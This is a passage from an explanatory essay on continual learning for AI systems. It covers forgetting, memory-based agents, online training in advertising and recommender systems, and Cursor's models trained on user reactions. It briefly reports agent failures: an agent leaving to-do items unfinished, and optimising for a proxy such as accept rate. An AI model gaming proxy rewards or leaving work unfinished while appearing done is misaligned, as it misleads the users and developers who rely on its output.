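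Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies that found RL causes less forgetting than supervised training on other people's examples. They favour the explanation that on-policy training mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the model already does, so the model stays closer to where it started. Self-distillation should share this advantage because it also trains on the model's own output.

The researchers tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on expert demonstrations of three skills, one after another. The skills were answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool and reasoning about medical cases. Each task was a single question or request, and the test examples were held out of training. Self-distillation improved each new skill while maintaining the previous ones, whereas with supervised training the model lost each skill after moving on to the next.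 In separate runs on a single skill, self-distillation also avoided significant losses on six general benchmarks, although they acknowledge that some degradation remains.

Self-distillation depends on how well the teacher uses the demonstration. On the tool task, the model chose correctly 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one, so the student had a lot to learn. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak a teacher, so self-distillation did worse than supervised training. On chemistry questions, self-distillation beat supervised training by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. It took about four times as long as supervised training. The experiment shows that a model can retain lessons from good demonstrations, but it doesn't show that deployment supplies them, since Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

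One of the ACuRL agents, UI-TARS, forgot much of what it had learned about presentations. After training on presentations, then a mathematics program, then spreadsheets, it scored 33.9% on presentations, keeping only 2.8 of the 9.6 points it had first gained there. Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting because its average over all six programs still rose, but someone who used it only for presentations would have noticed the decline. The other agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, retained more. It improved from 27.0% to 39.2% on presentations and still scored 37.3% after training on four other programs.

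It is unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining have already reduced it substantially, since developers train language models in several very different stages without destroying the results of earlier ones. But Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as language models grew. Developers also design their training stages to work together and can adjust the mixture of data before release, whereas the data from deployment depends on what customers ask for at the time.

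The essay's main concern is that models don't make enough use of old lessons when learning new ones, and preventing forgetting would not solve this. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they can't reliably learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

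## Learning through memory with fixed weights

A model whose weights stay fixed after release can still learn from its work through storage-based learning, which keeps notes, skills or past trajectories in an external memory. Adding a note requires no training run, and because the weights don't change, the model cannot lose old abilities to new training. However, a note helps only in sessions where the system finds it and the model acts on it.

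### From a trajectory to a note

Suppose again that a project's tests run only with a certain setting switched on. The system records the session in which the agent discovered this. A model reads the record, writes a short lesson and stores it under the project's name. When another request about the project arrives, the system retrieves the lesson and puts it in the context window, and the agent switches on the setting before running tests. If the project later drops the setting, a person or an automated process has to revise the lesson.

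*CHIME* (2026) writes one turn of this cycle as:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, τₜ, sₜ)

Mₜ is the memory before task t, xₜ is the task, τₜ is the trajectory and sₜ is the outcome. U is the procedure that updates the memory. The model's weights don't appear because they don't change.

Credit assignment is a problem here too. If an agent plans to edit the right function but makes the edit badly, a note that blames the plan would steer later sessions away from a good idea. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that traces each failure to one component of the memory, changes only that component, and accepts the change only if it passes a check on held-out tasks. After release, somebody would have to supply those tasks and a way to score them.

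### MUSE writes its own procedures

MUSE, an agent from October 2025, builds up a manual for office work. *Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm with chat, cloud storage and project-management software. Its 175 tasks take about 40 steps on average.

One agent divides a task into sub-tasks and attempts them in order, taking up to 20 actions per attempt. A second agent checks the results by comparing the first agent's claims with what the software displayed and looking for missing or altered data. It can also open files itself. If the sub-task succeeded, the checking agent writes up the steps as a procedure that is available immediately. If it failed, the checking agent diagnoses the failure and the first agent revises its plan. An attempt that runs out of actions may get one retry, in which the agent doesn't have to consult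 the stored procedures, in case they are wrong.

MUSE stores three kinds of memory:

- **Procedures** describe how to do a sub-task in a particular application. The agent sees only an index and opens the full text when it needs it.
- **Strategies** pair a difficulty with a way around it. They are short enough to stay in the context window throughout a task.
- **Tool tips** appear after the agent uses a tool and suggest what to do next.

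After each task, the checking agent merges duplicates and rewrites specific lessons in more general terms.

Yang and colleagues had MUSE work through 18 tasks three times, carrying its memory forward. They also measured what each part of the system contributed. Half of the score comes from the share of checkpoints completed and half from finishing the whole task.

| Configuration, using Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average time per task | Average score |
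|---|---|---|
| Planning agent alone | 620 seconds | 43.2% |
| With the checking agent | 895 seconds | 55.9% |
| With the checking agent and memory | 993 seconds | 64.6% |

Memory added 8.8 points to the score and about 98 seconds to each task. The checking agent raised this score more than memory did, although memory did more for the number of checkpoints. MUSE was tested on the same 18 tasks it had used to build its memory, so much of the gain could come from remembering how to do those particular tasks.

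Twelve difficult tasks that MUSE had not practised provide a better test. MUSE scored 23.7% on them without memory and 33.4% with it, a gain of six checkpoints out of 59. On all 175 tasks, it scored 51.8%, compared with 43.2% for the best previous system. This lead does not measure the effect of memory, because the previous system used a different model and design, and the 175 tasks include the 18 that MUSE had practised.

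The notes also helped another model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 28.0% on the 18 tasks without the accumulated memory and 36.8% with it. A company that replaces its model could therefore keep some of what the old one learned, whereas a weight update can't be copied into a model with a different design.

### JitRL changes the odds of each action

A model may ignore a note in its context window. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, instead use stored experience to alter the model's probabilities. Their method, JitRL, starts with a few candidate actions. The frozen model gives each one a logit, a raw score that determines how likely the model is to choose it. JitRL then adjusts the scores:

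z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · Â(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is a candidate action and z is its original logit. Â is an estimate of the action's advantage, and β sets how much weight experience receives.

JitRL estimates the advantage from memory. After each attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and scores every step. The system stores each situation and action with the total reward that followed, counting later rewards for less. When a similar situation arises, it retrieves the closest records. An action's advantage is the average reward that followed it in those records minus the average across all of them. Similar past situations provide the comparison that a trainer would otherwise get from repeated attempts. Actions with no record sometimes get a bonus, which shrinks as evidence accumulates, so that the agent still tries new things.

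One task asked the agent to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model initially preferred "Catalog" (logit 0.90) to "Marketing" (0.70). Because the reviews had turned up under "Marketing" in earlier attempts, JitRL lowered the logit for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the one for "Marketing" to 1.40. If these had been the only options, the chance of choosing "Marketing" would have risen from 45% to 73%. Li and colleagues prove that JitRL's rule gives the best possible trade-off between a high expected advantage and staying close to the original model's probabilities.

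WebArena is a set of tasks on working copies of websites. An agent using JitRL with Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task five times in a row and succeeded 51.4% of the time on the fifth attempt. An agent that didn't learn succeeded 36.3% of the time, and one that filled its context window with transcripts of past attempts succeeded 43.0% of the time. Customers rarely assign the same task five times, so in a second test JitRL could retrieve only memories of other tasks. Success still rose from 36.4% to 55.0% on a discussion forum, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

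The experiment cost $290 with JitRL and $200 without learning. Li and colleagues compare this with about $9,900 for WebRL, which updates weights and scored 46.1% on a shared test, against 60.0% for JitRL. But WebRL trained Llama 3.1 70B, so the difference in scores may come from the base models rather than the learning methods. JitRL also can't choose an action that the frozen model would never propose, and if the scoring model credits the wrong step, the adjustment pushes the agent toward the wrong actions.

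### Strategies, playbooks and products

Other systems differ mainly in what they store. *ReasoningBank* (September 2025) extracts general strategies from both successes and failures. It reports consistent improvements and less wasted exploration. Its memory improves further when the agent attempts a task several times and compares the attempts, which deployment seldom allows.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) followed in October 2025. The system attempts a task, reflects on the result and edits a playbook that it carries into later tasks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes letting an agent improve the editing method as well as the playbook. The paper claims higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, though this comparison comes from the paper introducing the competing method.

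Commercial agents use simpler forms of the same idea. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have predefined workflows for storing memories and skills, and the agent can choose what to keep and reuse within those workflows.

### Separating learning from ability

A strong model may do well on its tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, account for this by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh each time. They calculate its gain as:

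gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

The terms are the average reward with experience, the average reward without it, and the highest reward possible. A gain of 100% would mean that experience raised the average reward to the highest possible.

The benchmark has six sequences of problems: fixing code, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, forecasting sales, studying a fictional disease and playing poker. Each contains something that a model could not have learned before release. The database, for instance, has obscure column names and stores electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent answers 40 questions about it and scores higher when it needs fewer exploratory queries. After question 20, a migration changes some tables and makes part of what the agent learned obsolete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.205 per question without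 experience and 0.551 with it. The maximum is 1, so it achieved 44% of the possible improvement.

Results across all six sequences were lower:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, one continuing conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, automatic extraction and retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
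| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepads, but with GPT-5.4 it only tied with Mem0, and both figures are uncertain by several points. Which of the two works better also depends on the task. Mem0 gained more on the database and code tasks, whereas the whole history gained nearly twice as much as Mem0 on radio monitoring, where the agent had to remember every transmitter it had detected, including those that had since gone quiet. Keeping the whole history is also easier over a few dozen problems than over months of work.

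Memory sometimes made an agent perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 poker hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponents changed style several times during the match, so the agent may have done worse because it applied notes about one opponent to the next.

Other failures are easier to trace. In the sales sequence, an agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. When its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame. It let one result outweigh years of sales data. In the disease sequence, the agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, using earlier studies for groups that the current study didn't cover. It dismissed 28 groups as belonging to another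 study and gave them all the same estimate, although it had seen relevant evidence earlier.

### Can notes convey skill?

One argument for memory is that it lets an agent learn from a single example. MUSE can reuse a procedure after one success, and an agent needs to discover a fact, such as that prices are in cents, only once.

People can also read stored lessons, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* to inspect what several memory systems had learned. Deleting a bad note doesn't require retraining the model. Deletion is harder in a system like MUSE, which merges and generalises its notes, because a fact from a deleted session may survive in another note. Li and colleagues warn that stored trajectories may contain users' sensitive information.

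Patel used the saxophone comparison to argue that notes don't teach a skill. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave agents tasks that the same model had failed three times, and let three memory systems, including ReasoningBank, learn only from the failures. The notes helped the agents solve some of those tasks when they tried again, but rarely helped with new tasks and sometimes made performance on them worse. Extending one sequence to 800 tasks didn't change this.

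Many of the notes were wrong. Depending on the system and the test, 25% to 53% of the updates the researchers inspected gave the wrong cause for a failure, and 23% to 43% contained harmful advice. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page. The conditions were harsh because the systems weren't told that the attempts had failed. But even when the researchers kept only notes they had verified as correct, four of five configurations did no better on new tasks than they did without notes. Correct notes were often too specific to the original task.

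The agents learned much more that they could use elsewhere from successful attempts than from feedback on their failures. This makes learning from users harder, because users in the WildChat conversations complained far more often than they gave praise. A developer would need to identify successes from passed tests or edits that users kept.

JitRL allows a more direct comparison between giving a model advice and changing its behaviour, because Li and colleagues also tried giving the model the retrieved experience as text. On the shop administration site, the average success rate was 39.5% without memory, 48.4% with text and 52.3% with adjusted probabilities. Text alone therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement that adjusting probabilities did, and on the forum it provided more than four-fifths. Some of the benefit of experience does seem to be lost when it is given as text, but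 not most of it, at least when the model is learning where to click.

*EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used stored experience to raise robots' success rate on long real-world tasks from 20% to between 80% and 100% without changing any weights. The system learned procedures for combining tools and recovering from errors, which is closer to learning the order of steps than to learning a movement. None of these experiments tested anything like the editorial taste that Patel wanted his models to acquire.

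Wang and colleagues taught an agent one user's preferences and found that updating its weights had no real advantage over storing notes. Fallah and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks and found that weight updates worked far better than keeping records in the context window. One possible reason for the difference is that a single sentence can describe a preference for friendly remarks but may not be enough to explain how to recognise a new kind of attack.

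The two methods can also work together. *Evolving-RL* (2026) argues that memory can add only as much as the underlying model can extract and use, so it trains the weights to write and apply better lessons. This training would address the disease sequence, where the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. It would help less with a bed-frame forecast that nobody could judge until more sales came in.

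### Tasks that last for days

The published tests cover much shorter work than the proposal is meant for. MUSE took about 16 minutes per task. Problems in *Continual Learning Bench* take up to 40 steps, and each sequence contains 12 to 120 problems. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) simulates a student's whole time at college, but describes the tasks as lasting minutes to hours.

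The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. It has 120 sets of five linked assignments from 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the sets. Feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 points. These results show how hard the assignments are, but not how much memory helped, because the exam compared one submission with two rather than agents with and without memory.

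None of these studies shows that memory helps an agent with a single task lasting several days. In such a task, a wrong note from the first morning could mislead the agent for days before any result exposed it. Asawa and colleagues kept their sequences short because longer ones cost more, take longer to run and are harder to validate. Testing memory on long tasks therefore involves the same expense that makes long training rollouts unattractive.

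## Recommender and advertising systems that learn from live use

For more than a decade, companies have trained models on live use to choose advertisements, products and videos. These models learn almost entirely from what earlier users did. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They ruled out practice in simulation because nobody could generate realistic user behaviour, so they could only find out whether someone would watch a video by recommending it to them.

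### One advertisement, from search to update

Suppose someone searches Google for running shoes. Google finds the ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords, then holds an auction to decide which ones to show. The auction needs an estimate of how likely the person is to click each ad. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the model that made this estimate:

p = σ(w · x), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

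Here x lists the features of the search and the ad, such as the words in each. There can be billions of possible features, but only a few hundred apply to any one ad. The model has a weight in w for each feature, adds up the weights of those that apply, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability p.

Google shows the ad and logs the result y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The model then updates its weights:

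w ← w − η · (p − y) · x

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each weight update. If the model predicted a 5% chance of a click and η is 0.1, a click raises the weight of each feature present by 0.095, while the absence of a click lowers it by 0.005. The click has 19 times the effect because the prediction was further from that outcome. The model needs to process each example only once.

Google can learn from showing a person an ad once, because its system compares the result with its own prediction, much as an agent's result is compared with a critic's estimate. The system makes each prediction before it trains on the result, so McMahan and colleagues could use all their data for both training and testing.

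Giving each feature its own learning rate reduced the model's ranking error by 11.2%, where the team considered a 1% reduction large. Ranking error is the chance that the model ranks an ad that got a click below one that didn't. With separate rates, a weight that has had thousands of updates can move less than one that has had three. Rare features remained a problem because, in some of Google's models, half the distinct features appeared only once in billions of examples, which is too little to learn anything useful about them.

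### How fresh the data need to be

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) examined how quickly a model that predicts ad clicks goes out of date. Facebook's researchers trained a model on one day of data and tested it on the days that followed. Its predictions got worse as the gap grew, and training daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. Combining decision trees with logistic regression improved on either alone by more than 3%, so the choice of model mattered more than fresh data.

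ByteDance, which owns TikTok, shortened the delay between a user's action and the resulting model update to minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that matches each user's action with the features behind the recommendation and sends the pair straight to training. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent particular users and items. Only a small fraction of them change in any minute, so the system copies just those to the machines that serve users. Copying 100,000 changed embeddings means sending about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model can be several terabytes. The neural network that all users share changes more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

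The researchers tested different update intervals on a week of click data from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained on five days and simulated live updates over the next two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one. Updating every five hours raised AUC from 79.42% to 79.66%, and updating every half hour raised it from 79.43% to 79.80%. The five-hour cycle therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the half-hour cycle's improvement.

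In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training produced an AUC 14% to 18% higher than the comparison model's on each day. That gain is far larger than in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues don't say how often they retrained the comparison model. If it was badly outdated, continuous training would look better than it is.

ByteDance also found that losing some updates caused almost no loss of quality. It saves its training servers' state only once a day, so a server that fails can lose a day of learning. In its example, with 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users, such failures would affect about 15,000 users every ten days.

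### A purchase that has not happened yet

Clicks usually come within seconds, but advertisers often care more about purchases, which can take weeks. A system that updates its model every hour will record many future buyers as people who didn't buy. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls these records "fake negatives".

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, addressed this by training a second model to predict the delay. If a click eventually leads to a purchase with probability p, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with average d, then

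P(no purchase by time t) = (1 − p) + p · e^(−t/d)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but haven't yet. The chance that someone who hasn't bought will still do so is the second term divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose 1,000 people click on ads, 100 of them will eventually buy, and the average delay between click and purchase is two days. After one day, about 39 have bought. A trainer that counts the other 961 as failures learns a purchase rate of 3.9% instead of 10%, even though 61 of those people will still buy. After a week, only about three of the remaining 903 will still buy. The formula lets the trainer treat a missing purchase on the first day as weak evidence that the person won't buy, and after a week as strong evidence. The average delay has to depend on the ad and the user, because people decide on socks faster than on a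 sofa.

The trainer could instead wait for the final results, but then it would be learning from old data. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures this trade-off on about 16 million clicks from Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. The logs contained about 45% of the information about who would eventually buy after 12 hours, and nearly all of it after 30 days. With short waits, a model that counted every click without a purchase so far as a failure scored about two percentage points lower in AUC than one trained on the final results.

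Delays also vary between businesses. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes two companies whose longest recorded delays were 22.4 and 18.2 hours. It also describes a Criteo data set in which most purchases came within a day but some took up to 12 days.

Twitter tested a way to update its ad model immediately, without modelling how long users take to respond. One method in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) counts every ad as a failure at first, then adds it again as a success if the user responds. With 1,000 ads and 100 responses, the training data contain 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so the model learns a success rate b of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The true rate is b / (1 − b), or 10%.

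Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* measures how far each method's predictions beat a simple guess. This method scored 13.58, compared with 12.11 for Chapelle's approach and 7.81 for training without any correction. Two other corrections did about as well as Twitter's best, so correcting the labels seems to matter more than the choice among these methods.

Recent work updates models quickly while still learning from purchases that arrive late. *TWICE* (2026) trains its main model after a short observation period and uses later purchases to update only its model of the delay. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026), which Alibaba supported, extends the problem to predicting how much people spend. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with purchases net of refunds,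 where the delay before a refund follows the delay before the purchase.

Refunds are the closest match to an agent's work, because a merged bug fix can look like a success and turn out to be faulty weeks later. In Chapelle's problem, a failure can turn into a success, but a recorded purchase stays a purchase. A trainer could apply the same formula as for refunds, with p as the chance that a fault eventually comes to light. An edit that a user has kept for an hour would count as weak evidence of success, and one that has lasted through a month of use would count for much more. This works only if somebody eventually reports most of the faults.

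### Learning from an older version's choices

YouTube's training data came from earlier versions of its recommender and from other recommenders on the site. A video that those systems rarely showed had few chances to accumulate viewing time. For example, if the old system showed video A 90 times and video B 10 times, and each showing led to one minute of viewing for A and two for B, the totals would be 90 minutes for A and 20 for B. Training on those totals would favor A, although B is the better choice.

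Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record:

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Here a is the recommended video and s is the user's situation. The old system chose a with probability β, and the new one would choose it with probability π. If the new system currently chooses A and B equally often, A's records get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and B's get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted totals are 50 minutes for A and 100 for B, the same as if each video had appeared 50 times, so the update now favours B.

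The problem appeared in a simulation with ten items, where item 1 earned a reward of 1 and item 10 earned 10. The old policy (the rule for choosing items) showed the worst items most often. Without the correction, the new policy learned to choose items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. With the correction, it learned to choose the best item every time.

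The weights can become very large when the new policy favours something the old one rarely chose. One lucky result could then dominate an update, so YouTube capped the weights at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

Sequences make this worse because an exact correction also multiplies the weight by a ratio for every later recommendation in the session. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 50 later choices, the weight grows by a factor of 117, and if it is 10% less likely, the weight shrinks to about 0.5%. Chen and colleagues kept only the first ratio, which adds a small bias but makes the updates much steadier. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the ratios over several steps of a session.

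In live tests, the basic correction increased the number of videos people watched by 0.53% but had no statistically significant effect on viewing time. A second change accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. When a good video is already likely to appear on the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others. This change raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding such gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

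### Training on choices the system shaped

The bias in YouTube's data could build up. If a recommender shows a video often, the video collects more views, and a model that trains on those views recommends it even more. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect. When they corrected for the old system's choices, the share of recommendations from outside the most popular videos rose almost threefold.

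The correction greatly changed what people saw, but viewing time didn't change significantly, so the result doesn't show that the loop had done much harm. It also covers only one correction in one system. McMahan and colleagues noted a related difficulty at Google. They adjusted the model's predictions to match observed click rates, but those predictions also influenced which ads people saw, so they couldn't guarantee the adjustment's effect without strong assumptions.

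Reweighting can't help with choices the old system never made, because there are no results to weight until someone tries them. YouTube ruled out completely random recommendations because some would be inappropriate. Instead, it kept the best candidates on the page and chose the rest at random from other likely candidates. The random choices had no significant effect on viewing time. When the team gave such recommendations to 5% of users and trained a model on the results, viewing time among those users rose by only 0.07%.

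A system can also change the people or conditions it is learning about. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommender that alters users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content. Reweighting doesn't correct for this, because it only adjusts how much each old record counts, and those records show how people responded before the change.

In 2021, the ride service Lyft began using reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers, and it kept updating the system from the results. Each match moves a driver and so affects which matches are possible next. To account for this, the system learned the value of having drivers in different places. Behdin and colleagues report that it enabled millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Such a feedback loop isn't necessarily harmful if the system learns the consequences of its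 choices.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Recommender and advertising systems show that a model can improve continuously from live use without ever repeating an attempt. But they learn under easier conditions than an agent that works for hours.

| | Advertising and recommendation | An agent that works for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | One choice, or a session of brief choices | Hundreds of steps that build on one another |
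| Number of events | Billions of predictions a day at Google | Perhaps tens of thousands of long attempts a day at a large provider |
| Cost of an error | Usually an ignored ad or a dull video | Broken code, lost data or a wasted day |
| Clarity of the signal | A click or purchase is a definite event | Often a partial judgement, or none |
| Range of possible actions | A list of ads, or millions of videos | Any text or command |

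Data collected by an older version of a model is harder to reuse when episodes are long. YouTube counted rewards from up to ten hours after each recommendation, but it could treat the recommendations as largely separate choices. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. An update that ignores this may credit an action for success that only the old version's later steps made possible. Developers can correct for this by taking the ratio of the new version's probability of each action to the old version's and multiplying these ratios across the episode, but over hundreds of steps a few trajectories can dominate the update.

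With more events, a developer can detect smaller improvements. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a new version raises that to 50.5%. A standard statistical test would need about 157,000 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 90,000 attempts a day, the test would take all the traffic for three and a half days. Detecting an increase to 55% would take only about 1,600 attempts with each version. Advertising companies make progress by accumulating tiny gains, but agent developers will often be unable to distinguish gains that small from luck.

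Exploration is also riskier for agents than for recommenders. YouTube could include a few videos it was less sure about because users could ignore them. An agent that tries an unusual way to migrate a database may destroy the data, and the user can't choose another result instead. Staged release limits how many customers a bad version reaches, but it doesn't make the experiment safer for those it does reach.

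Advertising signals are clearer than the signals an agent gets from its users, mainly because everyone agrees on what happened. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) points out that the immediate reward, such as a click, is often only a proxy for the sale. But if nobody has bought anything a month after clicking an ad, the trainer can be fairly sure the ad failed. By contrast, if a user doesn't respond after an agent finishes a job, it could mean that they were satisfied, gave up, or never looked at the result.

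The range of actions is less of a handicap than it seems, because a language model already knows a lot about what a plausible bug fix looks like and can apply a lesson from one project to another. An ad model learns a lot about particular ads and users but knows little about those it has rarely seen, and ByteDance leaves out users and items that appear only a handful of times. Most long tasks are rare in the same sense, since nobody will ask for exactly the same work again. It is still uncertain how far a language model's lessons transfer between tasks, and click data can't resolve this. Cursor's autocomplete is the nearest language-model equivalent to these systems because it makes a huge volume of short suggestions.

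Some of the older techniques should transfer well. An agent's developer can record the probability of every token as the model writes it, which makes reweighting easier than at YouTube, where Chen and colleagues had to train a second model to estimate what the older recommenders would have done. A developer can also test a critic on each live attempt before training it on that attempt, as Google did with its click predictions. As at ByteDance, different parts of the system could be updated on separate schedules, with notes about a particular customer changing after every session and the weights that all customers share changing more slowly and after more testing.

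Coding agents have less reason than recommenders to train on new data quickly. Liu and colleagues argue that frequent updates matter because a user's interests can change within a minute, while patterns in language barely change over centuries. A coding agent needs to keep up with new libraries and changes in a project, but the ability to track down a fault stays useful much longer. For skills like that, a developer may gain more by waiting a week to find out whether a fix worked than by updating within the hour. If the developer updates the model during that week, though, the results will come from an older version, and the trainer will have to reweight them.

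## Coding models trained on their users' responses

The clearest public examples of language models that learn from live use come from Cursor. Cursor first trained Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor, on what programmers did with the model's suggestions. It then used a similar method on Composer, its coding agent.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't guess what the programmer will do next, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

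A separate filter could make that decision. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, which found that Copilot scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, with a reward that makes a poor suggestion worse than none. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

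0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is +0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The reward Cursor uses also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

Each request happens only once, so the trainer can't compare several attempts at it. The formula Jain gives uses the raw reward, which amounts to comparing every suggestion with zero. This is noisier than using a baseline tailored to each request, but Tab has enough traffic to make up for it. At its average rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in each 1.5- to 2-hour update cycle.

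The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same period and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers would welcome that, but it suggests that Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, and it isn't evidence that Tab can now write code that it couldn't write before.

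Accept rates can also mislead. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest accept rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code. By that measure its newer model improved by 20%, while its accept rate rose by 12%. GitHub says it trains each model before release and decides what to ship by testing versions on different users in live A/B tests, whereas Cursor uses live behaviour to change the model's weights.

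### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles longer tasks than Tab, and users react to it in more varied ways. Software in the editor turns those reactions into signals. Cursor then collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the signals into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If the new version isn't significantly worse, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

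Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. First, user reactions are a noisy reward, so each update needs a large batch of sessions to make visible progress. Second, the short cycle keeps those sessions on-policy or nearly so, which reduces the risk of pushing a change too far. For example, if users like one version's shorter explanations, a trainer that keeps learning from that version's sessions will keep shortening them even after they become too terse, because the data contain no reactions to the terser version.

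The team tested the method on Composer 1.5, with users who let Cursor choose their model automatically. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Except for the one in speed, these improvements are small. If the percentages are relative and one request in ten previously led to a dissatisfied message, the rate would fall from 10% to about 9.7%. A standard test would need roughly 140,000 requests with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Cursor probably has that much traffic, but Jackson and colleagues don't publish the number of requests, the margins of error or the original rates. They also don't say whether the reward included speed or whether responses became faster as a side effect.

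### Simulated computers and real people

Cursor puts a lot of work into making its simulators realistic. When training Composer 2, it ran a copy of its own servers so that the agent's tools would behave as they do for customers. However, Cursor's technical report defines a rollout as one request followed by the agent's actions and the tools' outputs, while a real user may interrupt halfway through or remember a requirement they forgot to mention.

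Cursor has to write rewards to discourage some behaviors that users would object to. For example, it penalizes Composer for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, engineers also watched for new bad habits, such as filling code comments with long passages of reasoning, and added rewards to discourage them when necessary. Live users react to such habits even if nobody anticipated them.

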